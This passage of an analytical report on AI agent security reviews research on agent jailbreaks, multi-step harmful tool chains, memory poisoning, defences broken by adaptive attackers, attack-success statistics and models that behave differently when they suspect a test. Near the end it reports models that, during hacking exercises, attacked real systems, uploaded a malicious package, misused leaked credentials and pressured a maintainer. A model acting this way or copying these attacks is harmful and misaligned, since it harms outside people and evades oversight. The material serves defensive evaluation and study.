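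Kumar and colleagues also tried to find out what caused the difference. In one test, they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat request to imitate the amount of text an agent reads. In another, they gave the model dummy tools but no browser. The long page made Gemini 1.5 more compliant but didn't help jailbreak the other models, and the tools alone had little effect. The full browser agent combined tools with long observations, a record of its earlier actions and its own standing instructions, so some combination of these was probably responsible.

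Their preferred explanation is that the models' safety training contained few examples of models acting as agents. If so, the failure is a case of mismatched generalisation, like the failure to refuse harmful requests encoded in Base64, and developers could reduce it by adding more examples of agents to the training.

Some BrowserART agents apologised, said they couldn't help, but carried out the next step anyway. A checker that searched for apologies would have counted these runs as refusals.

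### Does refusal in chat predict refusal in action?

Several later studies found similar gaps. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them on its own. It also cites a study in which wrapping models in a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared the safety of models' text with that of their tool calls and found a gap in every model it tested.

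Knowing that an action is risky doesn't seem to be enough to stop an agent from taking it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models could identify a risk and whether, as agents, they avoided it. Across nine models, the gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it had almost no correlation with general capability (−0.06). The models are old, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable agents will be safer by default.

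Giving a model tools can also make some attacks less effective. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) tested three attacks that each unfold over several messages on a small Llama model, using the same 200 harmful requests with and without tools.

| Attack | Success without tools | Success with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% |
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% |

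Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on. ActorAttack's success rate rose by only five percentage points when the model had tools, but the outcome changed for 74 of the 200 requests, with 42 newly succeeding and 32 newly failing. A test without tools would therefore have been a poor guide to which requests would succeed with them.

*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 38 harmful requests that it refused when they were worded plainly. Another model reworded each request over four rounds, and 15 of the 38 (39.5%) succeeded.

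Next, they built a sales assistant for an online shop out of six cooperating agents, all using the same model. They recorded 29 points at which the model was called and inserted the 15 successful prompts at each. The prompts worked 57% of the time when they arrived as user messages and 40% of the time as tool results.

The 57% covers only prompts that had already worked on the model alone, so the fact that it is higher than 39.5% doesn't show that the agent was more vulnerable. On average, those prompts failed 43% of the time when used on the agent.

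Wicaksono and colleagues also took 15 requests that had failed against the model alone and reworded them inside the agent's context. The reworded requests succeeded on average in 46% of cases where the context ended with a tool call and 37% where it didn't. They call these vulnerabilities "agentic-only", but they attacked the agent more persistently, using five rounds at many different points, compared with a single four-round search per request against the model alone. The successful prompts were 50% to 80% less effective when sent again, so some of the new successes were probably luck. The judge scored the harmfulness of the model's output, so the experiment shows more about how an agent's context affects refusals than about harmful actions.

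The comparisons differ in what they hold constant:

| Study | Same in both versions | Also changed, besides the tools |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Model, subject of the request, most of the jailbreak | Wording, number of steps |
| BrowserART | Model, meaning of the request | Web pages, history of actions, standing instructions |
| Wicaksono and colleagues | Model, harmful request | Conversation so far, number of attempts |
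| Dou and Yang | Model, harmful request, attack method | History of tool calls |

A model's refusals in chat give some indication of how it will behave as an agent. Without a jailbreak, the four models in the AgentHarm comparison ranked in the same order in chat and as agents. With the jailbreak, Haiku and Opus swapped places, and in BrowserART a low rate of harm in chat did not guarantee a low rate in the browser. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 showed that refusals may not even carry over from one kind of agent to another. Developers therefore have to test refusals with the tools that customers will use.

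### Harmless steps that do harm together

Some harmful tasks are possible only when a model can take actions. For example, a user might ask a file-management agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because it is now a duplicate, and finally to clear out old ZIP files. Each request is ordinary, but together they delete both copies of the document.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, built 483 test cases of this kind. Their software works roughly like this:

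1. One model plans a chain of two to six tool calls that only becomes harmful with the last call.
2. A second model runs the calls in the test environment and repairs any that don't work.
3. A third model invents an innocent-sounding request for every call except the last. These requests and the matching tool calls become a history in which the agent has already cooperated.
4. A fourth model talks to the real agent and has up to three turns to get it to make the last call.

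On average, 91.2% of the attacks succeeded across eight agents, including one built on GPT-4.1, and the rate exceeded 90% for all but one. But the agents never carried out the early steps, because the software had written that part of the conversation. The figure therefore measures how often an agent completes the chain when its history shows the earlier steps as already done, not how often an attacker could lead it through the whole chain.

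Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge such a history, for instance by taking over an account. They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the tools and data, which a company's own red team would have but an outsider usually wouldn't. Their attacks were much less successful without this knowledge.

STAC compares individual calls with the full sequence, not a chatbot with an agent. The test requires every call before the last to be harmless, so a filter that checks calls one at a time would find nothing to block in the early ones. Even the last call can look like routine tidying if the filter has no record of where the document went.

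Li and colleagues told the agents to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call before making it. This lowered the attack success rate by up to 28.8 percentage points on the first turn, but the rate never fell below 58.6%. Much of the protection disappeared as the attacker adapted. Lessons drawn from earlier attacks on the same environments held up better but did not solve the problem.

The three requests in the ZIP file example could also come from an honest user who had forgotten about the compressed copy, and a good assistant would point out the problem in either case. Testers can look for this failure by checking whether any copy of the document survives, without deciding whether the requests were malicious.

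### What red teams find in deployed agents

The experiments above used test environments built for research. Microsoft's AI Red Team also attacks deployed systems, and it has revised its list of failure modes in response. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes both the original and revised lists.

The first version, from April 2025, was based on interviews, threat modelling and Microsoft's early experience. It separated failures new to agents from older ones that agents made worse. The new ones included taking over an agent, impersonating one and manipulating the order in which agents work. The older ones included memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

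In June 2026, after a year of red-teaming deployed agents, Microsoft added seven failure modes to its list. OWASP had published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The table pairs each of Microsoft's additions with the OWASP entry that seems closest and gives an example based on the email assistant.

| Microsoft's addition | Example | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A calendar plugin comes with malicious instructions in its description | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
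| Goal hijacking | An article convinces the assistant that finishing the summary includes sending a copy to the article's author | Agent goal hijack |
| Trust escalation between agents | A hijacked scheduling agent claims to have an administrator's permissions, and nobody checks | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Visual attack | A web page contains text that the assistant can read in a screenshot but the user can't see | Agent goal hijack |
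| Session context contamination | An early email gives a false address for Alice, and the assistant relies on it an hour later | Memory and context poisoning |
| Plugin abuse | One plugin changes how the assistant uses another, trusted plugin | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| Disclosure of architecture | The assistant reveals its tools and the rules for when it must ask permission | None |

The lists include most of the same main dangers but categorize them differently. OWASP has one entry for hijacked goals, however the attack arrives, while Microsoft puts visual attacks in their own category. OWASP also has separate entries for unexpected code execution and for cascading failures, in which one agent's mistake spreads to others.

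The clearest difference between agents and chatbots is how much their disclosures help an attacker. A chatbot that reveals its standing instructions mostly embarrasses its developer, but an agent that reveals its tools and approval rules gives an attacker knowledge that Li and colleagues, in STAC, had to assume the attacker already had. Microsoft's testers often got these details just by asking, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on knowing them. A red team that counts only completed attacks could miss this weakness, because the disclosure does no harm by itself.

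The testers could often bypass steps requiring human approval. They frequently combined indirect prompt injection with memory poisoning, since one successful injection could affect many later sessions. Contaminating a session was also very effective, and most of the systems could not detect it because no single step looked wrong.

These findings come from real products, so they are good evidence that the weaknesses exist in practice. They are much weaker evidence about which weakness is the most common, because Microsoft describes the frequencies in words such as "high" rather than giving counts, and red-teamers tend to repeat attacks that work.

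Microsoft's categories overlap as well. Malicious text in a plugin's description could count as supply chain compromise, plugin abuse or goal hijacking, depending on whether the tester looks at where it came from, what it exploited or what it achieved. Jailbreak lists that mix several properties have the same problem. The overlap doesn't matter much for a testing checklist, but it would distort a coverage figure.

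### Which of these are jailbreaks?

The failures differ in what a developer would have to fix. Some are old techniques that arrive through new channels, some are faults in the system's permissions or architecture, and some involve harm that builds up over many steps.

Malicious plugin descriptions, text hidden in web pages and most goal hijacking are old techniques used in new channels. The attacker still has to write something that persuades the model, and a taxonomy such as PIAtlas can classify it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection to the model's failure to separate instructions from data. Chu traces the attacks on agents' tools to a similar fault in agents, which add tool results to their context without marking how far to trust them.

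Some visual attacks are an exception because the images may contain no words for a taxonomy of wording to classify. Chu cites an experiment in which changing less than 5% of a web page's pixels, too subtly for people to notice, fooled browsing agents 67% of the time.

Faults in permissions or architecture include agents that accept each other's claims about their rank and plugins that can interfere with one another. An attack may use a familiar false claim of authority, but the danger comes from the fault rather than the wording. If the email assistant gives administrator rights to any agent that asks, even a polite and honest request will get them. Xu and colleagues accordingly list different root causes for faulty tool calls and for breakdowns between cooperating agents.

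Testing a grid of techniques can make one fault of this kind look like many separate weaknesses. Suppose the email assistant is allowed to email anyone without asking the user, and attacks succeed in 12 of the 18 combinations of technique and channel. The testers have found 12 ways to exploit one permission. Requiring the user to confirm each new recipient might block all 12, while training the model against one technique would leave 11.

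Jailbreak taxonomies are worst at classifying harm that builds up over many steps. In STAC, the requests are designed to look innocent and the attack depends on their order and combined effect, so classifying the text of each request reveals little. Similarly, in a contaminated session, a false but ordinary statement early on can affect a decision much later.

Microsoft concludes that testing the model alone won't reveal trust escalation or session contamination, and that testers need to run tasks from start to finish. It recommends making the seven additions mandatory in red-team coverage. A team could do this by keeping its grid of techniques for persuasive text and adding a separate list of failure modes, each with at least one scenario and a checker for the system's final state.

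### Memory poisoning as a test case

Damianakis and Psounis argue that existing categories of attack also cover agents, because the new channels carry familiar constructions. An attacker can hide an instruction in a plugin description or a calendar invitation, but the ways of making a model obey it are the same.

Memory poisoning is a good test of this argument because it seems specific to agents. Chu gives the example of a customer-service agent that keeps notes on its users. A customer with a complaint sends it a receipt containing an instruction, in microscopic text, to remember that this customer's large refunds don't need checking. The agent handles the complaint normally and saves the instruction in its notes. Six weeks later, it finds the note while dealing with another request and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund, though the records of both conversations look routine.

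The attack text fits PIAtlas easily because it is an instruction that tries to change the agent's rules. Damianakis and Psounis are right about this, and their taxonomy would help testers vary the wording. But the label would be the same even if the agent had no memory and the instruction expired at the end of the conversation. The label doesn't record the delay, that the agent saved a stranger's text as a fact, or that a note could override the refund policy.

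Other kinds of memory poisoning don't contain an instruction. Chu cites PoisonedRAG, an attack on agents that look up answers in a collection of documents. Adding as few as five documents to a collection of more than 10,000 produced the attackers' chosen wrong answers over 90% of the time. If a planted document says that Alice has a new email address, the assistant may send her private messages to a stranger while doing exactly what its user asked. This attack isn't a prompt injection by Damianakis and Psounis's own definition.

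Chu also describes gradual drift, in which an agent's memory fills with material from biased sources until the agent's behaviour changes. This can happen without an attacker or any single harmful entry. The reply from Damianakis and Psounis therefore works for planted instructions, but not for false facts or drift.

Testing memory poisoning also requires longer scenarios than AgentDojo's single requests. For the email assistant, testers would need at least two sessions, with memory that persists between them. In the first, the assistant reads the poisoned article. In the second, the user makes an unrelated request that should make the assistant retrieve the stored note.

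The attack then works only if the assistant saves the note, finds it again, and acts on it. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, each given success at the step before, the whole attack works 20% of the time. Reporting only the 80% would exaggerate the danger, while reporting only the 20% would hide how easily strangers can write to the assistant's memory. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which uses ordinary queries and has an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures whether the malicious entry gets into memory, so the rate of harm could be much lower.

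Testers should also run the second session with a clean memory. Otherwise they can't tell whether the note caused the mistake or the assistant would have made it anyway.

### How much research covers slow attacks?

Chu's survey of 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026 indicates how unevenly researchers have studied these problems. It divides an agent system into seven layers. Four belong to a single agent: the underlying model, reasoning, memory and tools. The other three are coordination between agents, the ecosystem of plugins and suppliers, and governance, which includes logging and accountability.

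The survey also sorts attacks by how long they take to do harm. Fast attacks act immediately or within one session. Slow ones include poisoned memories that take effect in a later session, hidden triggers planted in a model during training, and gradual drift. A paper can count in more than one category, so the 116 papers produce 144 entries.

| | Fast attacks | Slow attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
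| Layers within one agent | 76 | 30 | 106 |
| Coordination, ecosystem and governance | 29 | 9 | 38 |
| Total | 105 | 39 | 144 |

Chu argues that slow attacks on the three wider layers are the most severe threats, and emphasises that only 9 entries, or 6.3%, concern them. We would expect about 10 if an attack's speed were unrelated to the layer it targets. Slow attacks make up 24% of the entries for the wider layers, compared with 28% of those for single agents. The small number therefore mostly reflects a general shortage of research on slow attacks and on whole systems.

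The counts are also somewhat uncertain. Chu classified all the papers alone and put ambiguous ones in the lower layer and the faster category, which would tend to produce the gap that the survey reports. But the survey included 26 recent papers under an exception for neglected topics, which would tend to narrow the gap. The search left out most conference talks and company red-team reports, where work on complete systems is more likely to appear.

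*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a separate review of 85 papers and reports strong agreement between its reviewers. About 66% of the papers dealt with what agents perceive and 4.7% with the actions they take. Only three (3.5%) covered agents that run code.

The lack of benchmarks may matter more than the lack of papers. Chu found no benchmarks that tested attacks lasting beyond a single session, so developers who want to know whether an assistant's memory is safe probably have to write their own test scenarios.

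## How far can a low attack success rate be trusted?

If a company reports that attacks on its email assistant succeed 1% of the time, the assistant may be hard to attack, or the testers may have attacked it badly. Another team could get a very different figure for the same assistant, because the result also depends on the attacker's skill, the number of attempts, the scenarios chosen, what counts as a success and the safeguards in use.

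*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Nassi, 2026) reports attacks on nine production agents, including coding tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 30 times each. Planted commands meant to take effect at once succeeded at most 3% of the time, while those meant to take effect later succeeded 43–83%. A team that tried only immediate commands would have reported that all nine agents were nearly immune.

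The choice of scenarios can affect the attack success rate even when the attack text stays the same. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) put identical text in different parts of an agent's environment and found that agents resisted it better in some places than in others. PromptArmor advertises FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, and reports a success rate of 2.4%. If that is right, the attack success rate against the same model would be zero on every other known benchmark.

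Tests also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In the competition behind IPI Arena, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user, according to Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. This rule produces a lower rate than counting every hijacking would, although all 13 models still failed at least once. Safeguards can also lower the rate. Anthropic's probes cut Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% of attempts to 2.05%.

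### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the original tests had typically used either a fixed set of old attacks or automated attacks that used little compute and weren't designed for the defence being tested.

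Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its original benchmark and sometimes on others. They used four kinds of adaptive attacker: two that learn by different mathematical methods, one that searches by repeatedly altering earlier attempts, and human testers. For each defence, they picked the attacker they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. They also ran an online contest with over 500 participants.

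| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
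| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
| Check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The adaptive figures aren't a fair way to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attackers differed. PIGuard's 71%, for example, doesn't show that it is the best of the 12.

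These results may overstate what a stranger could do, because the attackers had extra help. Some could see how suspicious a filter rated each attempt, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't limit computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computing that would take. But inside knowledge doesn't explain all of the attackers' success. Against MELON, the attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

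These defences protected models that are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The lasting result is that a near-zero score against fixed attacks barely predicted how well a defence would work against a determined attacker.

A low score against a single automated attacker isn't conclusive either. On a subset of the scenarios, the static attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human testers collectively succeeded every time. The humans had the advantage of numbers but often knew little about the target. Nasr and colleagues conclude that tests like these can't prove a defence robust and can at most show that determined attempts to break it failed.

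### From one attempt to a hundred

Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose every attempt on every scenario has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so ASR@100 is about 87%.

Suppose instead that attacks succeed 20% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 2% per attempt. But 100 attempts at each scenario will almost certainly succeed in the weak tenth and can't succeed in the others, so ASR@100 is about 10%.

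Claude Opus 4.5 falls between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its results on a Gray Swan benchmark with strong attacks. The table compares these results with what we would expect if every scenario were equally easy to break.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary agent, all scenarios equally weak | 2% | 18% | 87% |
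| Imaginary agent, a tenth of scenarios weak | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5, if all scenarios were equally weak | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

The simple calculation is only slightly too high at ten attempts but far too high at 100, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others. It could be too low for an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts would be better than early ones.

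Testers therefore can't calculate ASR@100 from ASR@1 and have to make all 100 attempts. They should report the success rate after several different numbers of attempts, along with the number of successful attacks in each scenario. If an agent fails repeatedly in a few scenarios, its developer can look for what those scenarios have in common. If every scenario has a few failures, a persistent attacker will probably succeed in any of them.

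A scenario may still be breakable after 100 failed attempts, because an attack that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

### What zero successes prove

When Damianakis and Psounis ran AgentDojo's stock attack once on each of IPI Arena's 41 scenarios, it never worked. If the true success rate on such scenarios is p, and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is:

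(1 − p)^41

If the true attack success rate were about 7%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 41 scenarios, and at higher rates the chance would be smaller. So at 95% confidence, zero successes in 41 scenarios still allows a true rate of about 7%. When no attack succeeds, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios, and getting it below 1% takes 299 scenarios.

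An attack success rate estimated from only a few successes is also uncertain. AutoPI succeeded in six of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%.

These calculations depend on what counts as an independent test. AgentDojo has 949 pairs of tasks but only 35 attacker goals. For an attack that failed on every pair, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.3% if all the pairs were independent. If the outcome depended entirely on the attacker's goal, there would be only 35 independent tests and the limit would be about 8%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between.

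Repeating a scenario has the same problem. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode in Claude Code. This setting replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

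*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a more informal experiment in which anyone could email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to get it to reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked.

| Test with no successes | Attempts | Scenarios | Upper limit if every attempt is independent | Upper limit if only scenarios are independent |
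|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock attack on IPI Arena | 41 | 41 | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode | 720 | 72 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Public email challenge | Over 6,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 95% |

The last column gives the share of similar scenarios that the same attacks might break with the same number of attempts. This figure is almost useless for the email challenge, which tested one agent with one secret. The emails also weren't independent attempts. The agent at first read them in batches, and a few obvious attacks led it to treat everything that followed as suspicious, until Irarrázaval had it read each email separately. The agent also had instructions not to reply to emails, which made a leak harder.

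The limits apply only to the kinds of attack that were tested. Rehberger's success rate was far above both limits for Auto Mode, but that doesn't make the limits wrong, since they covered only attacks like those in the 72 scenarios. Similarly, AutoPI's adaptive search later broke 14 of the 41 IPI Arena scenarios. A larger sample of the same attacks would have narrowed the limits without revealing either weakness.

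### Attacks that fail for the wrong reasons

An attack can fail because the agent never reads it or can't carry out its instructions. In the AgentDojo runs by Shahriyar and colleagues, the planted text reached the model only 42% of the time. At that rate, a 10% attack success rate across all runs would mean a success rate of about 24% in the runs where the model read the text. Making an agent better at finding web pages might therefore raise its attack success rate, even if the model is no more likely to follow the attacks it reads.

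The record of a run often doesn't show why the attack failed. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs and found that they rarely refused explicitly and that more capable models weren't necessarily more robust.

Testers can start each run at the point where the agent reads the attack, which gives it fewer chances to fail by accident. Gray Swan did this with 85 recorded runs for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and chose attackers' goals that the agent could achieve in a single turn. The report acknowledges that a model may behave oddly when it takes over another model's half-finished work. It also acknowledges that Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models, so other models may look more robust than Claude partly because the attacks weren't designed for them.

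### When the checker is wrong

Checker errors matter most when the attack success rate is low. FAR.AI's automated checkers missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones. Suppose a checker with the same error rates scores an agent that attackers hijack in 1% of attempts. It correctly counts about 0.8% of all attempts as successes and wrongly counts another 2.3%, so the measured rate is about 3%, and three-quarters of the reported successes are false. If the true rate were 50%, the same checker would report about 39%, making a weak agent look more robust than it is.

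A simple checker can make the same sort of mistake. *第二週回顧* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese tutorial series on AI security, describes a test in which the model refused an attack but quoted the attacker's marker text in its refusal. A program that searched only for the marker would have counted the refusal as a successful attack.

Adaptive attackers make checker errors a bigger problem because they pursue whatever the checker rewards. Nasr and colleagues warn that if a model is the judge, an attacker may learn to fool it instead of hijacking the agent. When there are only a few reported successes, testers can easily check them all by hand. They also need to read a sample of the reported failures, since a checker that misses successful attacks can produce an attack success rate of zero.

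### Tests the model has already seen

Once a benchmark is public, its attacks can end up in a model's training data, either by accident or because a developer deliberately trains on them. The model may then learn to recognise those attacks without becoming much better at resisting others. Nasr and colleagues found that defences supported only by near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

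This doesn't prove that the benchmarks had leaked, because training on a narrow range of attacks would have the same effect even if none came from the test. A better check is to write new scenarios of the same kind and difficulty and compare the results. If attacks work much more often in the new scenarios, the model has probably learned something specific to the old test.

Keeping a benchmark private helps, but testing a model on its developer's servers still sends the developer the test items. Benchmarks also become too easy. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. The Gray Swan benchmark replaced it and has since grown. CAISI recommends that testers keep improving and expanding shared evaluations.

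### Attackers with unrealistic advantages

A test can also overstate everyday risk. AutoPI's attacker learns from a record of every failure, whereas the people who emailed Irarrázaval's assistant usually got no reply. Damianakis and Psounis say their figures don't estimate the risk from real attackers or set an upper limit on what attackers outside their threat model could do. An attack success rate of 43% in such a test doesn't mean 43% of malicious emails would hijack the assistant.

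Permissive tests are still useful for finding weaknesses before attackers do, particularly in agents that resist simpler attacks. A low attack success rate in a permissive test is also better evidence of robustness than the same rate against a weak attacker.

Even if each attempt has a low chance of success, attacks can do a lot of damage when many people use the agent. An attacker who sends one email to each of 100,000 assistants, with a 0.1% chance of success each time, will hijack about 100 of them, and no single user would see a long series of failed attacks. Estimating everyday risk therefore also requires knowing how many attacks agents encounter and what a hijacked agent could do. An attack success rate measures neither.

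### Changing one factor at a time

Many things affect the rate, so it is hard to tell why two results differ. INFUSE found that attack success was associated with run length, but treats this as a reason for controlled experiments, not as evidence of a cause. Long runs might give attacks more opportunities, but hijacked agents might also take extra steps that lengthen the run.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, October 2026) describes a study of 14 models that uses an adaptive attacker and varies one factor at a time, which is a sound way to find causes. If testers change only where the planted text appears, for example, they can attribute a difference in results to its position, provided the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing 14 models also helps show whether an effect is specific to one of them.

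One of the design's two limitations is that it can miss factors that matter only in combination. Suppose a plain command in an email hijacks the assistant 5% of the time. Disguising the command or moving it to a calendar invitation makes no difference on its own, but doing both raises the rate to 60%. Testers who changed only one factor from the starting point would conclude that neither mattered. They would have to test at least some combinations to find the problem.

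The other limitation is that an adaptive attacker changes its text to suit the conditions. If it writes one attack for emails and another for calendar invitations, both the wording and the channel differ. The comparison is still fair if the attacker has the same abilities and budget in both cases, but it measures how vulnerable each channel is after the attacker has adjusted to it. *Where You Inject Matters* can isolate the effect of position more cleanly because it uses the same text in every position. It separately trains an attacker to choose both the text and the position, which is closer to what a real attacker would do.

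Salbego is also the founder, chief executive and red-team lead of ClawSecure, which sells security for AI agents. The study therefore has the same conflict of interest as Gray Swan's and PromptArmor's rankings, and an independent replication would be very useful.

Even a well-controlled test can be too small. Eric compared ten kinds of attack using the same application, data and set of five random seeds, after realising that earlier tests under different conditions weren't comparable. The most successful kind worked in three of its five runs. The 95% interval for that rate is about 15% to 95%, so the experiment provides little evidence about which kind of attack is strongest.

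### What a report should state

Damianakis and Psounis note that researchers and vendors now recommend reporting the number of attempts behind each attack success rate. Readers need several other details to interpret it. The table lists a reasonable minimum, with an imaginary test of the email assistant as an example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and its permissions | Named versions of the model and harness; the agent can send email without confirmation |
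| Safeguards | Injection filter on, with separate results for the filter off |
| The attacker's knowledge and methods | A named model rewrites failed attacks; it knows the user's task and sees tool calls, but not the filter's scores |
| Scenarios | 120 unpublished scenarios, each with its own task and attacker's goal, and an account of how the testers chose them |
| Techniques and channels, including those that failed | All six PIAtlas classes, in web pages and emails; calendar invitations untested |
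| Rule for success | Alice receives the phishing link |
| Checker errors | People reviewed every reported success and 200 reported failures; the error rates are given |
| Exposure and ability | The model read the attack in 112 scenarios; without an attack, it completed 90% of user tasks; it could send the link when the user asked |
| Results by number of attempts | Attacks broke 1 scenario on the first attempt and 6 within 100 attempts |
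| Uncertainty | 6 of 120 is 5%, with a 95% interval of 2–11% for similar scenarios and the same attacker |

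## Do agents behave in tests as they do in use?

Even a carefully reported attack success rate measures only how an agent behaved in a test. The email assistant's test environment differs from a real one because Alice is fictional, her mailbox is small, another model may be making up the tool results, and some safeguards may be off. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

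A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse than it would in use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes suspecting an alignment test from suspecting a simulated environment. A model that thinks its alignment is being tested may behave unusually well, so the test understates the risk. If it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may decide that nobody can get hurt and behave worse than it would in use.

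### How often do models suspect a test?

For the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic's investigator examined the model's internal activity in transcripts of alignment audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the model's recognition of a test seemed to shape a specific choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure is much higher partly because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought.

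Cheema's main complaint is that the system card doesn't estimate how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that invites cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the environment measures how agents behave. Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57% to 53%). Peralice chose the line because it had seemed especially telling in earlier work, and calls the result very tentative.

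None of this gives a correction factor for an attack success rate. Suppose attacks on the email assistant succeed in 2% of test runs, and the assistant suspects a test in 43% of runs and never follows planted instructions when it does. If its suspicion is unrelated to the quality of the attack, the rate without suspicion would be about 3.5%. But a well-aimed attack may be what makes the assistant suspicious. In the worst case, every suspicious run would otherwise have ended in a hijacking, and the rate would be 45%. If suspicion instead makes the assistant careless, the rate in use could be below 2%. The 43% also comes from alignment audits and may not apply to tests with planted instructions.

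### Simulated exercises with real targets

In 2026, several models attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. In all four, an outside company had built a hacking exercise with a fictional target. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one scanner to get into that company's live database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified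 them as real.

Anthropic first thought the models had attacked because they believed everything was simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated only 1% as real in its written reasoning.

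Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted against outside systems in about 45% of these replays. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays.

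UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026, when it gave seven models simulated company networks to break into. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Here the testers had deliberately turned on internet access and disabled the safeguards against cyberattacks. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, and planted a prompt injection for other people's coding agents. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

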